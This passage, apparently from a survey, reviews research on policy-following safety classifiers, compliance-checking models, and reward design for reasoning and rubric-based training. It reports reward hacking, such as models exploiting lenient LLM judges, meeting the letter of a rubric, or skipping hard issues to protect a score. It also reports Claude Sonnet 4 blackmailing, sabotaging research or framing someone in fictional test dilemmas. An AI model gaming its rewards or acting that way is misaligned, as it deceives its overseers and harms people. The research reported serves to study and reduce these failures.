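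### Tests with rules that change the verdict

Bai and colleagues tested SingGuard on 2,000 examples in four equal groups, with irrelevant rules mixed into each policy as distractions. The table compares SingGuard's reasoning mode with Qwen3-VL 8B, a general-purpose model. The first column shows whether and how the correct verdict changes from SingGuard's standard policy to the one in the prompt.

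| Right verdict | Qwen3-VL 8B | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe under both | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe under both | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Unsafe becomes safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Safe becomes unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |

Average accuracy was about 65% for Qwen and 74% for SingGuard. All of the improvement came from the two groups where the right verdict is "unsafe". SingGuard caught 66.4% of violations, compared with Qwen's 45.2%, and its false alarm rate was only slightly higher (18.1% compared with 15.9%), so it was better at telling violations from acceptable content, not just stricter. But it was no better at letting content through when the policy no longer prohibited it, and it missed 43% of the posts that became violations under a new rule. A larger Qwen model that reasons before answering averaged 71% without SingGuard's training.

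Calvi and colleagues tested Shieldstral on a separate set of categories, with different language models writing the texts. Each question came with one text that broke the rule and another that broke only a similar rule, so a model that flagged everything harmful would get the second text wrong. Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3 out of 100. The smaller of the two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which is nearly seven times Shieldstral's size and reasons before answering, reached 94.1.

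On a validation set, a version of Shieldstral trained only on public data scored 61.1, and adding the rewritten texts raised this to 84.4. But about 62% of the examples in that set were violations, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 76.7. The version trained only on public data scored below that, and the version that also used the rewritten texts scored less than eight points above it. Combining several trained versions into one model raised the score to 88.7.

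Having a model write out its reasoning doesn't reliably help it follow a custom policy. On two sets of tests with such policies, Nemotron 3.5 averaged an F1 of 0.85 with or without reasoning. With reasoning on, its score rose from 0.72 to 0.83 in a scenario about games but fell from 0.86 to 0.73 in one about film.

### A real platform's rules, as instructions or as examples

The policies in these tests were mostly written for training or testing models, but in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) used the rules of Bluesky, a social media platform. They labelled 4,000 posts, including 1,000 chosen at random. They then compared giving a model about 3,000 words of written policy with giving it examples of past moderation decisions, made up of ten posts for each label and ten safe posts.

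On the random posts, Gemini 3.5 scored an F1 of 0.60 with written rules and 0.59 with examples. GPT-5.6 scored 0.41 and 0.42, and Gemma 4, a smaller open model, scored 0.52 and 0.47. Bluesky's own moderation scored 0.22 because it caught only 12% of the violations. Only about 27 of the random posts (2.7%) were violations, so these scores are imprecise. A difference of 0.01 is too small to be meaningful, but the gap between Gemini and Bluesky's system is large.

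Using the examples multiplied the cost of running Gemini by 2.7 and that of GPT-5.6 by 32, and made Gemma more than six times slower, mainly because the model had to process dozens of extra posts and their images for every decision. The examples also came from Bluesky's past decisions, and about 16% of the posts Bluesky had flagged were safe in the researchers' view, so better examples might have worked better.

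Typical examples of each violation worked best as precedents. Choosing the past posts most similar to the new one led to far too many flags, particularly for rudeness.

Detailed written rules had the opposite effect. Models given only the labels' names and short definitions flagged far more posts than people did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the share they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. This fits the idea that models apply their own notion of rudeness when the policy is open to interpretation. Some of the added detail came from the company that supplies Bluesky's automated filter, because Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use.

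### When a policy-reading classifier flags too much

Majumdar and colleagues also gave the Bluesky policy to two specialised safety classifiers. On the random posts, Llama Guard 4 scored an F1 of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. The general-purpose model it was built from scored 0.44. This result is unsurprising for a classifier trained on a fixed list of categories.

Shieldstral, however, was trained on varied questions and did even worse, scoring 0.13 against 0.35 for the corresponding general-purpose Mistral model. It flagged 96% of the violations, but also 34% of all random posts, including about a third of the acceptable ones.

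Much of the gap between this result and Shieldstral's F1 of 91.3 on unfamiliar categories comes from how common violations are. If violations and acceptable posts were equally common, Shieldstral's error rates on Bluesky would give an F1 of about 84. But 97% of the random posts were acceptable, so at the same error rates only 7% of its flags were correct. The form of the policy may also matter, because Shieldstral was trained on one short question at a time and here received a long document. An operator could try asking it a separate question about each of Bluesky's rules, although false alarms from many questions would add up.

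### Relabelling past cases instead of retraining

Platforms can also adapt to a new policy without training a model on it or asking a model to read it. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, describe a system of this kind for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform also known as RedNote. It works in four steps:

1. A model called NoteCap extracts the main claim of a post, its topic and tone, and any phrases that may be risky.
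2. A second model converts this summary into a list of numbers, so that a program can measure how similar two posts are.
3. The program finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of past cases.
4. Each of these that is similar enough votes for its own label, and the label with the most votes wins.

If no past case is similar enough, a person reviews the post. When the policy changes, moderators relabel the affected cases instead of changing the models. NoteCap needed training once, on 100,000 annotated posts, to learn to summarise posts rather than apply a particular policy.

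The researchers tested the system on posts that might stir up hostility between men and women, with four levels of risk. They then changed the policy, which changed the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. CaseLaw's average recall, the share of each level's posts that it labelled correctly, fell only from 83.9% to 82.8%. The recall of a model fine-tuned to classify the posts fell from 76.6% to 65.6%, which is close to what one would expect if it had ignored the change. With a fifth of the labels different, it would then have been right about 61% of the time, plus any old mistakes that happened to match the new labels.

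The comparison favours CaseLaw, because its library of 40,000 cases contained thousands of verdicts under the new policy. If a fifth of the cases changed, moderators had to find and relabel about 8,000. CaseLaw avoids having a model interpret the new rule mainly by having people apply it first. When a model reads the policy, someone only has to edit the policy's text, but the model may apply the new rule badly.

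Voting by similarity probably suits judgments about tone and implication better than exact requirements. A lease that gives nine hours' notice is nearly identical as a text to one that gives twelve, but only the second meets a code that requires at least ten. An outage report that omits the number of customers affected may also closely resemble one that includes it.

### Learning a standard from expert ratings

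Some standards are hard to write down. A philosopher may know a strong objection from a weak one without being able to list everything that makes it strong. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, published in August 2026, describes an attempt to teach a model this kind of judgment from ratings that experts gave to critiques of arguments in areas such as philosophy, decision theory and AI safety strategy.

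The model, Qwen 3.6 27B, reads an argument and a critique and predicts a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing any reasoning. Its rating is the average of the digits, weighted by the probability it gives each one. If it gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the rating is 7.4. Training moves the probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, so it penalises a near miss less than a distant one. The experts therefore don't have to write out reasoning for the model to learn from, which takes far longer than giving a rating.

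The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways, and each time the trained model ranked the test critiques better than the original model did. It closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. In one of the five splits, the error in ranking pairs of critiques fell from 0.111 to 0.076, and to 0.053 when the researchers trained for four times as many passes through the data. That longer run used only 262 expert-rated critiques.

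Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques, especially those written by models. In one test set, experts had rated 58 model-written critiques at 0.1 or less out of 1. The original model rated 29% of these at 0.9 or above, and the trained model rated none that high. The trained model might only have learnt to give low ratings to the fluent, confident style of model-written text. To check, the researchers reworded the critiques and also translated them into Mandarin. The improvement remained after rewording. It was less consistent in Mandarin, where the trained model did worse than the original in two of the five splits. Longer training greatly improved the Mandarin results in the one split where the researchers tried it.

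These tests make it unlikely that the model relied on exact wording. The researchers acknowledge that it could still have relied on cues that survive both changes, such as how a critique is organised or which kind of objection it raises. They hope to use the judge as a reward when training models to write better arguments, and that training would reinforce any use of such cues.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the judge follows written criteria. Its instructions stayed the same throughout training, so it could have learned the experts' standard from their ratings alone. If somebody rewrote the instructions to put originality above rigour, the judge might well keep rating critiques as before.

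## Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

A model might judge that the web-hosting company's outage report breaks the policy because it withholds the cause, but the policy allows this while the security flaw is unrepaired. The report does break the policy in other ways, so the verdict would be right for the wrong reason. Rewarding the verdict alone would reinforce the mistake, and the model might then reject a compliant report that withholds a cause legitimately.

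Rewarding only the verdict rewards bad reasoning more often when there are few possible verdicts. Suppose 30% of a model's answers rest on sound reasoning and are always right, while the other 70% are guesses. With two equally likely verdicts, half the guesses are right, so only 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.35), or 46%, of the rewarded answers rest on sound reasoning. If the answer were a number that a guess got right once in a thousand tries, the share would be 99.8%. This kind of reward may therefore work less well for compliance than for mathematics.

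### One point for the right verdict

*Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. For each case, the model must decide whether a law permits it, prohibits it or doesn't apply. The laws are the GDPR, the EU AI Act and HIPAA, which covers medical privacy in the United States.

The researchers started from OpenThinker 7B, a version of Qwen2.5 7B trained on worked solutions to science and mathematics problems. They fine-tuned it on about 5,000 worked compliance answers from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, then applied the reward using PPO, a reinforcement learning method older than GRPO. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

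| Model | GDPR | HIPAA | AI Act | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.1 | 76.7 | 47.2 | 70.7 |
| OpenThinker 7B | 87.3 | 81.4 | 70.5 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.7 | 87.7 | 81.2 | 86.5 |
| OpenThinker after fine-tuning | 91.7 | 86.0 | 84.3 | 87.4 |
| OpenThinker after fine-tuning and reward | 92.2 | 88.4 | 84.3 | 88.3 |

The final model beat Qwen by 17.6 points on average, but only 0.9 of those points came from the reward. The HIPAA test set has about 43 cases, so the last rise in the HIPAA column is one more right answer. Across all three laws, the reward added about four right answers in roughly 1,270. A program that always answered "prohibited" would score about 78% on the GDPR cases, because 78% of them are violations.

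The reward helped much more when the model hadn't seen the worked answers, raising Qwen's accuracy on the AI Act by 20.3 points. Although the reward covered only verdicts, it also raised accuracy on descriptive questions, such as who had sent the information in a case, from 71.8% to 75.3%. The main results don't include a score for the written reasoning, so they don't show how many correct verdicts relied on the wrong article or a misread fact.

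### Reasoning that the model doesn't use

A model can also write out reasoning that has little effect on its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 40 tasks, such as puzzles, that a program can mark. They tested whether a model relied on its reasoning by cutting the reasoning short at different points and making the model answer at once. They tested whether the reasoning was complete by having a second model work out the answer from it, with and without the original question, and checking whether the two answers agreed.

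After Qwen2.5 3B trained with a reward for answers alone, it relied less on its reasoning in 19 of the 40 tasks, and its reasoning was less complete in 17. On tasks where reliance and completeness both ended low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. Reliance and completeness both improved reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

Fine-tuning on a few worked explanations before the reinforcement learning largely solved the problem. On eight of the worst tasks, 64 explanations raised the completeness score to about 0.65, from less than 0.1 without them. Adding either measure to the reward also improved the reasoning without lowering accuracy. Context Reasoner was also trained on worked answers first, so its reasoning may be better than we would expect from its reward alone.

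Yu and colleagues favoured tasks with more than two possible answers, and yes-or-no verdicts could make the problem worse. Neither of their measures checks whether the reasoning is valid, so a model that consistently relied on a clear but mistaken reading of a law would score well on both.

### Rules that a program can solve

*NormWorlds-CF* (Zhang, 2026) builds small artificial worlds so that reasons can be marked automatically. Each world consists of facts, rules, priorities between rules and a question. In one, Alice is an apprentice on an emergency rescue, and the question is whether she may enter an archive. Rule 1 forbids apprentices to enter. Rule 2 permits entry for an emergency rescue and takes priority over rule 1.

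A solver finds the rules that apply, identifies conflicts between them and uses the priorities to settle those conflicts. Here it returns "permitted", with rule 2 as the decisive rule and rule 1 as the defeated one, and lists the facts that support the verdict. It can do the same after an edit to the world:

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the priority of rule 2 | Unresolved conflict |
| Remove the emergency | Forbidden |
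| Add an irrelevant fact | Permitted, for the same reasons |
| Reorder the facts and rules | Permitted, for the same reasons |

This is a stronger form of the changed-rule test because the solver supplies both the verdict each altered rule requires and the reasons for it. Sadhu and colleagues altered rules without knowing which verdict each one required.

Rewarding the reasons also separates mistakes in the proof from mistakes in the verdict. A model that answers "permitted" but cites rule 1 has the right verdict and the wrong proof. Zhang uses "falsification" for the ability to explain why a verdict is wrong, such as why "forbidden" is wrong for Alice. An auditor needs this ability whenever a company claims an exemption it isn't entitled to.

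### Perfect verdicts without explanations

Zhang fine-tuned copies of a small model on different kinds of answer and tested each copy on every kind. Each score is the share of answers that were exactly right.

| Trained on | Verdict | Proof | Falsification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Verdicts | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Verdicts and proofs | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Verdicts, proofs and falsifications | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

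The copy trained only on verdicts got every verdict right but produced no correct falsifications. Adding proofs to the training led to perfect proofs but still no correct falsifications. Defending the winning rule and rejecting a losing argument therefore appear to be separate skills.

The scores of zero exaggerate the failure. A falsification counted only if every part was right, and the first three copies had never practised writing one. The copy trained on verdicts correctly named the wrongly used rule 56% of the time. The experiment shows that training on verdicts doesn't teach a model to give full explanations, but the model may still have understood something about the rules.

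### Why equal rewards teach nothing

Zhang next used GRPO, which gives each answer in a group an advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *m*) / (*s* + *ε*)

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, *m* is the group's average reward, *s* is the standard deviation of its rewards, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

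Suppose the reward is 1 for an answer with no mistakes and 0 for any other. If all four answers in a group contain a mistake, each reward equals the average of 0, so every advantage is 0. The group then gives the model no guidance, even if one answer was nearly right and another was nonsense. Four perfect answers have the same effect, because each reward equals the average of 1.

A reward with partial credit might give the four flawed answers 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.21, so the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, and training now reinforces the answer that was nearly right.

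Hard tasks produce many groups with equal rewards. If each answer has a 10% chance of being perfect, about 66% (0.9⁴) of groups of four contain no perfect answer.

### Three rewards compared

For the comparison of rewards, the model reads a world and an edited version of it, and records what changed. It names which of the four kinds of edit in the archive example was made. It also lists any changes to the verdict, the facts and rules supporting it, the status of each argument, and the conflicts between arguments.

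Zhang tried three rewards, all of which also pay for correct formatting:

- The verdict-only reward pays for reporting the change in the verdict correctly.
- The all-or-nothing reward pays for a record with no mistakes.
- The partial-credit reward, called MR-GRPO, pays for each correct part of the record. It also deducts points for confusing edits that change the result or its reasons with edits that change neither.

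| Percentage correct, unless stated | All-or-nothing | Verdict only | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3 1.7B** | | | |
| Kind of edit | 24.2 | 22.1 | 33.8 |
| Whether the edit matters | 29.2 | 26.7 | 37.5 |
| Change in the verdict | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| **Qwen3 4B** | | | |
| Kind of edit | 60.8 | 54.0 | 59.4 |
| Whether the edit matters | 79.0 | 70.3 | 78.1 |
| Change in the verdict | 61.0 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
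| All listed changes | 43.1 | 43.5 | 44.3 |
| Groups with equal rewards in training | 44.2 | 31.7 | 10.8 |

Partial credit did best on the first two measures for the smaller model, but all three versions did badly. The 240 test pairs contain equal numbers of each kind of edit, so a program that always named the same kind would score 25%. That program would also be right half the time about whether the edit matters, which is better than any of the three versions did. The published counts imply that the partial-credit version identified none of the harmless edits correctly.

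The larger model's results, averaged over three runs, are more useful. Compared with the all-or-nothing reward, the verdict-only reward made the model better at reporting changes in the verdict but worse at identifying the edit that caused them. The model had learnt to report meaningful edits too often, which improves its accuracy when the verdict has changed but lowers it otherwise. The partial-credit reward improved verdict reporting as much, with little of that harm.

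Partial credit also cut the share of groups with equal rewards from 44% to 11%. The model got more of the parts right, but the share of records with every listed change correct rose by only about one percentage point.

The training didn't carry over well to new rule structures. On worlds with kinds of priority chain and conflict it hadn't seen in training, the 1.7B model named 25.8% of edits correctly, about the same as guessing, whether it was trained with the all-or-nothing or the partial-credit reward. It had trained on only 480 pairs of worlds, all with artificial rules, so larger models with more varied training might do better.

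### Harder cases instead of a richer reward

Another way to avoid equal rewards is to train on cases that the model gets right about half the time. Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *FinGuard* using self-play, in which a model creates its own practice material. They first fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on artificial examples based on 3,120 Chinese financial regulatory documents and then gave it two roles.

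As the generator, the model receives a category of violation and an instruction to write either a safe or an unsafe customer query. As the guard, it classifies that query several times. The guard earns 1 for the intended label, 0 for the wrong one and −0.5 for an answer in the wrong format. The generator's reward depends on *s*, the share of the guard's answers that match the intended label:

*reward* = e^(−(*s* − 0.5)² / (2*σ*²))

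The reward is highest when *s* is 0.5, and *σ* controls how fast it falls on either side. The system discards queries that the guard always gets right or always gets wrong.

On an expert-labelled test, self-play raised F1 on queries from 84.1 to 90.2. About 73% of those queries were violations, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored about 84, the same as the model before self-play. F1 on chatbot responses, which the self-play did not cover, rose only from 84.7 to 85.4.

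Dou and colleagues also adapted the model to ten unfamiliar policy documents without any human-labelled examples, and F1 rose from 68.4 to 93.6. But all 100 test queries were violations, so the scores show only that the model caught 88 of them instead of 52, and don't measure false alarms.

The method still rewards only verdicts, and it may favour unclear cases. The generator gets the same reward for a difficult query that the guard gets right half the time as for an ambiguous one that the guard gets right half the time by guessing. If the generator writes an unsafe query when told to write a safe one, the guard may be rewarded for calling it safe.

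### Paying for reasoning that changes the verdict

SciRM's second stage gives an extra reward for correcting a wrong score. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar bonus to train a policy-reading classifier at the bank Capital One. When the classifier uses reasoning to judge a message against a policy, it also judges the same message and policy without reasoning, and the reward depends on both verdicts.

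| Verdict without reasoning | Verdict with reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1.5 |
| Right | Right | 1.0 on a hard case, 0.8 on an easy one |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.25 |

As with SciRM, the bonus adds little incentive to correct mistakes in particular. On a hard case, a right verdict after reasoning earns 2.25 more than a wrong one, whether or not the verdict without reasoning was right. The bonus probably has more effect on when the model reasons, since the model can skip reasoning for policies it treats as easy. A judge's score for the quality of the reasoning also scales the reward.

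On policies held back from training, the classifier scored an F1 of 86.6 without reasoning and 88.2 when it reasoned about every policy. It also scored 88.2, in about a third less time, when it chose which policies to reason about.

### Court judgments as trees of issues

No solver can produce the right reasons for most real legal disputes, but a court's judgment explains which issues mattered and how the court decided them. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) turned these explanations from 24,406 Korean judgments into rubrics.

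Each rubric is a tree. The claimant's demand and the court's final order are at the top, and the parties' arguments are below them, each with the court's conclusion. In one case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy demand payment after a death. The company has to pay if the death was an insured accident, meaning one that was sudden, unforeseen and external. Whether it was external depends on whether the person choked or instead fainted because of an existing illness.

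Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the facts and built each tree from the judgment, then revised the tree in a second pass. The researchers checked and corrected the 300 test cases by hand. They included only cases in which the law determines the order, and excluded those in which a judge has discretion, such as claims for damages.

A model receives the facts and the demand, predicts the order and explains its reasoning. Its score out of 10 is

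*score* = 5*F* + 2*c*/*N* + 3*k*/*N*

where *F* is 1 if the order is right and 0 if it is wrong, *N* is the number of issues below the top of the tree, *c* is the number that the answer covers, and *k* is the number that it both covers and decides correctly. An answer with the right order that covers three of four issues and decides two correctly scores 5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 8. An answer with the right order and no discussion of the issues scores 5.

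### Better verdicts from rewarding the issues

Lee and colleagues used GRPO to train one copy of Gemma 3 4B with this score as the reward and another with a reward for the final order alone. The average test score rose from 4.02 to 4.77 with the issue-tree reward and to 4.31 with the order-only reward.

That comparison is biased towards the copy trained on issue trees, because the test used the same score as its training. But that copy also got more final orders right than the copy rewarded only for final orders. This is the best evidence among these studies that rewarding the reasons can improve the verdict, although each result comes from a single training run.

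The issue-tree reward also made the model cover fewer issues. Lee and colleagues suggest that it learnt to avoid subtle issues because a mistake about one can lead to the wrong order. The scoring rule rewards this avoidance. In a case with six issues below the top of the tree, mentioning one more adds a third of a point, while the right order adds five. Mentioning an issue that the model would decide wrongly therefore lowers the expected score if it reduces the chance of the right order by more than about 7 percentage points.

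A compliance checker trained this way might skip the hardest requirements, which may be the ones a human reviewer most needs to see. A larger reward for coverage might help, but the researchers didn't test one. Giving the untrained model relevant statutes and precedents raised the score by about 0.4 points and improved both coverage and correctness.

### Who marks the reasons

LLM judges assign both the training rewards and the test scores, based on whether an answer covers an issue and reaches the court's conclusion. Gemma 3 27B graded answers during training and Gemini 2.0 Flash graded them in the test, so the model couldn't succeed merely by exploiting one judge's biases.

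Two groups of Korean lawyers marked answers to 44 cases and agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87. The GPT and Gemini judges agreed with the lawyers at 0.62 to 0.74, but Gemma 3 4B reached only 0.20. Gemini 2.0 Flash was more lenient than the lawyers, often treating similar legal concepts as the same. A model trained with a lenient judge could learn to use vague terms that seem to cover several issues.

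The trees made the marking more consistent. Judges agreed with each other more when they marked issues separately than when they gave one overall score from 0 to 10, even though those giving an overall score could read the whole judgment.

*Unilaw-R1* (2025) describes a legal model trained with a much smaller judge, Qwen2.5 7B, which assesses whether the model's reasoning is logically consistent and legally valid. The small judges agreed only weakly with Korean lawyers, which is a reason to check such a judge against experts before using it as a reward.

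### From solvable rules to legal text

A solver's logic needs no such check, but a solver can only apply rules written as code. Zhang writes the code first and generates the text from it, so the two always match. Legal text, however, already exists, so someone has to translate it into code.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLogic*, start from logic problems written in ordinary language and translate them into Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The model argues that a claim is true, then that it is false, and then that the information is insufficient to decide. Lean checks the proofs in the first two arguments. GRPO calculates a separate advantage for each argument and adds it to the advantage for the whole answer:

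*total advantage* = *A*(*whole answer*) + *λ* × *A*(*argument*)

The weight *λ* controls how much the separate arguments count. A valid proof can therefore receive credit even when the final answer is wrong. Across six benchmarks, the method beat the best alternative by an average of 1.8 to 6.4 points, depending on the model. Part of this gain may come from letting the models repair failed proofs during the test.

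Lean can't detect a mistranslation. It also can't check the argument that the information is insufficient, because that argument contains no formal proof. In a compliance check, the reasons for some of the hardest verdicts, those that depend on missing evidence, would therefore go unchecked.

*DeonticBench* combines a solver with real laws and policies. Dou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B to translate its rules and cases into Prolog, then trained the model further with a version of GRPO. On the hard baggage questions, with worked examples in the prompt, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 15.9% to 53.5% and GRPO raised it to 55.2%. On housing law, macro-F1 rose from 35.1 to 42.0 after fine-tuning, then fell to 41.0 after GRPO. No version of the model reached 10% on the hard questions about how much tax somebody owes. Fine-tuning clearly helped with baggage fees, but the test sets are too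 small to show whether GRPO helped.

None of these studies trained a model on artificial rules and then tested it on legal documents, so there is no direct evidence that skill with a solver's rules transfers to legal text. The evidence for transfer between kinds of legal tasks is better. After compliance training, Hu and colleagues' model rose from 63.5% to 72.5% on LegalBench, a collection of 162 legal reasoning tasks. About two-thirds of the gain came from fine-tuning.

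The closest evidence on transfer from formal problems comes from comparing Qwen and OpenThinker before either had any compliance training. Learning from science and mathematics solutions raised average accuracy on compliance verdicts from 70.7% to 79.7%, mostly because of gains on AI Act cases. It also lowered accuracy on descriptive questions about the cases, such as who had sent what to whom, from 72.2% to 60.7%.

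## Training models to hold their own answers to a standard

A model that can notice a missing customer count in someone else's outage report may still omit the count from its own report. Developers therefore also train models to meet a standard in their own answers, such as a list of principles for a chatbot or a rubric for one medical question. In most of these methods, an LLM judge decides which answers meet the standard, so the model can also learn the judge's mistakes.

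### Criticism and revision

Anthropic, which develops Claude, introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. The method starts with a model trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and has two stages.

In the first stage, the model answers a harmful request, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi. Developers then give it a principle from a short written list, the "constitution", and prompt it to explain how its answer falls short of that principle, then rewrite the answer. After several rounds, they fine-tune a model on the final versions. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each request, and a model picks the one that fits a principle better. Developers use these choices to train a scoring model, which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. People write the principles but don't have to label thousands of answers as harmful or harmless.

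*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces today's rubric rewards back to this method. The main change since then is that newer rubrics are written for a single request, while a constitution applies the same principles to every request.

### Recalling the policy

A model trained this way gives better answers, but nothing requires it to think about the principles as it writes them. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in December 2024, trains a model to do so:

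1. A reasoning model receives a request and the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy. It reasons about how the policy applies, then answers.
2. A judge with access to the policy discards the poor examples.
3. Developers delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune a model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers. The model has to learn to recall the rules, because it can no longer read them.
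4. In reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the policy scores the model's answers.

The model can then apply a long policy without an operator pasting it into every prompt. But, as with PAM, the model could keep applying an old rule after OpenAI had changed it.

### Which training carried over

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested which training data improves a model's behaviour in situations unlike those in the data. In their main test, Claude Sonnet 4 faced fictional dilemmas in which it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different data.

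| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

To get answers with more ethical reasoning, the researchers added instructions to the prompt, such as to act openly and within established rules, then deleted those instructions before training. Deliberative alignment likewise puts the policy in the prompt to get answers and removes it before training.

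Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate automated audits, which look for many other kinds of misbehaviour. The advice data improved both, although in that data the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on dilemmas like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

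Most of the benefit of the advice data came from a step in which Claude reread each draft answer alongside the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote the answer to fit. The constitution is now a detailed account of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time. The step closely resembles the criticism and revision of 2022.

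Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than showing it the right action. The drop from 15% to 3% is fair evidence for this, since both datasets showed good behaviour in the same kind of dilemma. The better answers may have differed in other ways, though. The advice data differs from the rest in topic, format and editing, so its success is harder to explain. All the experiments also used one company's models.

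The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs, which cut blackmail from 65% to 19% in another experiment. They worried that a model might learn to recite the constitution's standards without meeting them. Models that recalled the constitution better blackmailed less often. But the trained models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

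### Paying for each item on a rubric

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics into rewards for open-ended questions in medicine and science. A language model reads a question and a reference answer and writes between 7 and 20 criteria. The model in training, Qwen2.5 7B, writes 16 answers to the question, without seeing the rubric. GPT-4o mini then judges whether each answer meets each criterion, and its verdicts set the reward for GRPO:

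*reward* = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ

where *w*ⱼ is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Essential criteria weigh 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A "pitfall", something the answer should avoid, weighs 0.9, and an answer earns that weight by avoiding it.

Suppose a model has to write an outage report for the web-hosting company. Its draft gives the times, includes the statement "we are committed to preventing recurrence", and leaves out the number of customers affected.

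| Criterion | Weight | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the start and end times | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Names an action against recurrence, with a deadline | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| States how many customers lost service | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoids naming a customer who hasn't agreed | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses plain language | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | 2.2 / 3.9 = 0.56 | 3.2 / 3.9 = 0.82 |

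The draft breaks the company's policy whichever judge reads it, yet it earns more than half the full reward even from the strict one.

In the main comparison, the best version of the method scored up to 31% higher than training with a plain rating from 1 to 10 did on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. GPT-4o mini both gave the training rewards and graded this test, so part of the gain may come from learning what GPT-4o mini accepts. The gain was up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions, where the choice of grader matters much less.

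The best version gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating instead of using the formula. This seems to conflict with Fox and colleagues' finding that separate verdicts catch more omissions, but Gunjal and colleagues set the formula's weights by hand, and poor weights could produce an inaccurate score even from accurate verdicts. A generic rubric used for every question did worse than rubrics written for each question.

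Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, also let the model see part of the rubric while it wrote practice answers. Within each group of answers, the model saw the most criteria for one answer and none for another, and the researchers phased out this help as training went on. With ordinary rubric rewards, an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B rose from 23.4 to 52.0 on 500 HealthBench questions. With the temporary help, it reached 56.4.

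### Shallow compliance

An answer can meet the wording of a requirement but defeat its purpose. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a request for a one-sentence restaurant review that uses the word "delicious" at least five times. A program that only counts the word would accept "The food was delicious" with "delicious" repeated dozens more times. Using that program as the reward in training would reinforce such answers.

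Zhou and colleagues recommend an LLM judge with a rubric that also covers coherence and information. Their example of a good answer, a review that praises the soup, the noodles and the dumplings, reads much better but has two sentences when the request was for one. Its first sentence alone would have met every requirement. A judge that considers the purpose of an instruction can evidently miss an explicit requirement, such as a sentence count, that a simple program would have checked correctly.

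A medical example from the same study shows how loosely a judge can match an answer to a rubric. A user who kept vomiting asked for help, and the untrained model suggested calling emergency services if the vomiting continued for another day or two. The answer apparently earned 8 points for recommending emergency care "immediately" and lost 6 for recommending it before asking about other symptoms.

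### How a judge's errors reach the model

In the outage example, the lenient judge gives the vague promise the same credit as "We will patch the remaining servers by 30 April." Training therefore doesn't reward the model for finding out what the company plans to do. If the vague version is easier to write or avoids losing points elsewhere, training will favour it. Training also doesn't penalise omissions that the judge misses, and LLM judges miss many.

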